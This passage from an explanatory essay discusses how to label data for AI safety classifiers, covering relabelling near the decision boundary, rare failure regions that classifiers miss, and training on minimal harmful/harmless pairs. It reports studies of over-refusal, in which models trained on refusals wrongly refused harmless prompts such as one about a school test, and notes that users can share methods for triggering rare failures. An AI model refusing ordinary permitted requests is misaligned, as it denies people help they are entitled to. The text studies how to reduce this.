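
Unreliable labels can still be useful. The annotators who labelled uncertain prompts for Ferrao and colleagues often disagreed, but they usually chose neighbouring points on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". Their labels changed 15.2% of the dataset's verdicts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels, the average F1 score was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new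 ones. The gain could be partly chance, since the uncertainty ranges they report for other classifiers extend about 0.012 to either side. But it suggests that careful relabelling near the boundary at least doesn't make the classifier worse.

### When failures form several separate regions

Even perfect labels along one boundary give no direct information about a second failure region elsewhere. This is still difficult in engineering, where Kanjilal and Bect (2026) call multiple important failure regions a prominent challenge in estimating failure probabilities. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, developed a version of subset simulation for problems where the usual chains may miss parts they should explore. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, warns that the standard method depends on assumptions about the failure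 domain that aren't immediately obvious.

Suppose a million model outputs include 100 failures of type A and 10 of type B. The classifier catches 95 of the type A failures and none of type B, so it misses 15 in total. The developer can refine the boundary around type A or look for type B.

| Use of the labelling budget | Type A missed | Type B missed | Share of all failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
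| Starting point | 5 | 10 | 13.6% |
| Perfect boundary around A | 0 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Same accuracy on B as on A | 5 | 0.5 | 5.0% |

Suppose there are 100 failures of type A and 10 of type B, and the classifier misses fewer than 10 of type A but all of type B. Learning to recognise B then removes more misses than perfecting A, even though B is rarer. If the classifier still missed 20% of type A, refining that boundary could remove 20 misses, twice as many as learning to recognise B. Labels near a known boundary are therefore most valuable early on, while the classifier still makes many mistakes there.

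The table also understates the importance of B if people misuse the model deliberately. A failure that is rare in ordinary traffic can become common once someone finds out how to cause it and shares the method.

B is much harder to find. Random labelling would take 100,000 labels on average to reach the first example. Uncertainty sampling may never choose one if the classifier confidently rates type B as safe. Walter's exact walks end in a random failure, so each has a 1 in 11 chance of ending in B. A 95% chance of finding at least one would take 32 walks, or about 5,900 scored outputs. This assumes that the score rises towards both kinds of failure and that the chains can reach both. If the score comes from a classifier trained only on A, the walks will mostly lead back to A.

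What the classifier learns about one kind of failure sometimes carries over to another. In Silcock and Löwe's tests, this happened with sports articles but not with hate speech against other religions. A developer can't tell in advance whether this will happen.

Grouping similar texts before labelling can help. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* describes a method that looks for clusters whose texts mostly share a label, and in the worst case it needs no more labels than ordinary training. If the ten type B outputs in a pool of a million form one of 500 clusters, labelling one output from each cluster would find them. But if they are scattered through a large cluster of safe texts, a few labels from that cluster will almost certainly miss them.

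### Pairs that differ in one important way

The case for labelling near the boundary is stronger when texts have similar wording but clearly different verdicts. For example, a request for help to "bomb" a building and a request for help not to "bomb" a school test share a word, but few people would disagree about which is dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses the school test as an example of a prompt that a classifier might wrongly flag if it relies on alarming words.

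If every training example with the word "bomb" is harmful, a classifier can reduce its training error by flagging the word. Adding safe texts that use the word makes flagging it less accurate, but adding thousands of random texts about cooking or travel wouldn't. Harmless school chemistry plays a similar role in Anthropic's training set.

Pairs like these should avoid some of the noise problem because the texts are close in wording without being borderline under the policy. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built test requests from regional AI regulations in 13 language settings. For each rule, they wrote a request that broke it, then changed the request as little as possible to make it acceptable. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time on average. That figure also covers disguised requests and borderline replies, so it doesn't show whether the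 simple pairs were easier to judge.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested the effect of training on pairs. They wanted a language model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions. Training it only on refusals raised the share of manipulative requests it refused from 9.47% to 84.75%. But it also raised the share of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%.

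The team then added training pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model seems to have become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, not just less willing to refuse. On the rough assumption that its tendency to refuse followed a normal distribution of equal width for each kind, raising the threshold enough to cut wrongful refusals to 4.16% would have left it refusing only about 54% of harmful prompts. However, the team made the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so real users' requests may be harder for the model.

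A small number of well-chosen harmless examples can also outperform a large general collection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) searched harmful training data for phrases that seemed to trigger refusals and wrote 248 harmless examples around them. Models trained with these examples balanced safety and wrongful refusals better than models trained with about 22,000 general instructions. Both this study and López-Ávila's trained the model that answers users, not a separate classifier, but a classifier can learn to rely on alarming words in the same way.

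Ferrao and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier that had to describe the user's aim before giving a verdict. In six of the 71 false alarms that a later training method corrected, the original classifier had described the aim in much the same words but still classified the prompt as harmful. More examples of what users mean might not have fixed those errors, because the classifier had to learn to give the aim more weight than the wording.

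Pairs also have drawbacks. Language models can write them far more cheaply than the people Lin and colleagues paid, but someone still has to check that the small change reverses the verdict. Training on too many pairs could also teach a classifier to ignore words that are useful evidence in ordinary traffic, which may be one reason refusals of harmful prompts fell slightly in the political experiment.

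A developer can write such pairs only for known kinds of failure. In the example with two regions, pairs could teach the classifier to separate type A from similar safe texts, but nobody could write a pair for type B until someone had found or imagined a type B failure.
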